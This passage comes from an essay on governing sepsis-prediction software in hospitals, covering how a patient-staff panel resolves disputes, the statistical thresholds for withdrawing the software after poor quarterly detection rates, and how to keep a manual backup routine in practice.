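If the panel still disagrees, a reasonable rule is that a change needs a majority of the patient members and a majority of the staff members, because in an ordinary vote the five staff could always outvote the four patients. Without both majorities, the existing threshold stays in place, and the board decides within 30 days and sends every member its written reasons. If either group believes the existing arrangement is dangerous, it can ask the safety officer to pause the system until the board decides.

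This rule favours whatever the hospital already does, and the board isn't neutral, since it pays for the nurses' time. Appointing an outside chair or publishing the board's reasons could help. But somebody has to make the final decision, and the board is already responsible for the consequences.

### When to withdraw the system

Before launch, when nobody yet depends on the system, a hospital should agree on what would trigger its withdrawal. Suppose sepsis software caught 80 per cent of cases in testing and the panel sets a minimum of 70 per cent. Every three months, doctors review the records of 100 patients who turned out to have sepsis and count how many the software flagged in time to help.

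They have to start from patients who had sepsis, because a list of warnings would leave out the patients the software missed. Whether a warning came in time matters too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluations use the highest score a patient reached. That score may have come after the doctors had already started treatment.

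If the software catches fewer than 70 of the 100, the hospital investigates and wards resume their earlier checks alongside the software. If it catches fewer than 70 again in the next quarter, the board withdraws it. This rule would rarely remove good software. If the true rate is still 80 per cent, the chance of a result below 70 in any one quarter is about 0.6 per cent. If the true rate has dropped to 60 per cent, that chance is more than 97 per cent, and the chance of two such results in a row is about 95 per cent.

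A small hospital with 20 cases a quarter can't rely on the same rule. Even if the software's true rate is 80 per cent, in almost 9 per cent of quarters it would catch fewer than 14 of the 20 cases and so fall below the same minimum. The hospital should assess a whole year's cases together or combine its results with those of similar hospitals.

Some problems should end the system's use without waiting for two bad quarters:

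- The supplier changes the model without notice, and the hospital can't return to the version it tested.
- The hospital no longer has anyone whose job is to act on the warnings.
- The software misses one group of patients at twice the rate of the others, and nobody can correct this within three months.
- Staff keep missing planted errors whatever the hospital does to help them.

Withdrawal is safe only if people can still work without the system. At Duke, emergency doctors would need to recognise sepsis without a phone call from a nurse. The hospital should therefore practise its backup routine once or twice a year, ideally during planned maintenance. It should also tell patients and staff why it withdrew the software, and keep the final results where the next project team will find them. If the supplier later offers an improved version, the panel can compare it with that record before deciding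 whether the hospital still needs it.
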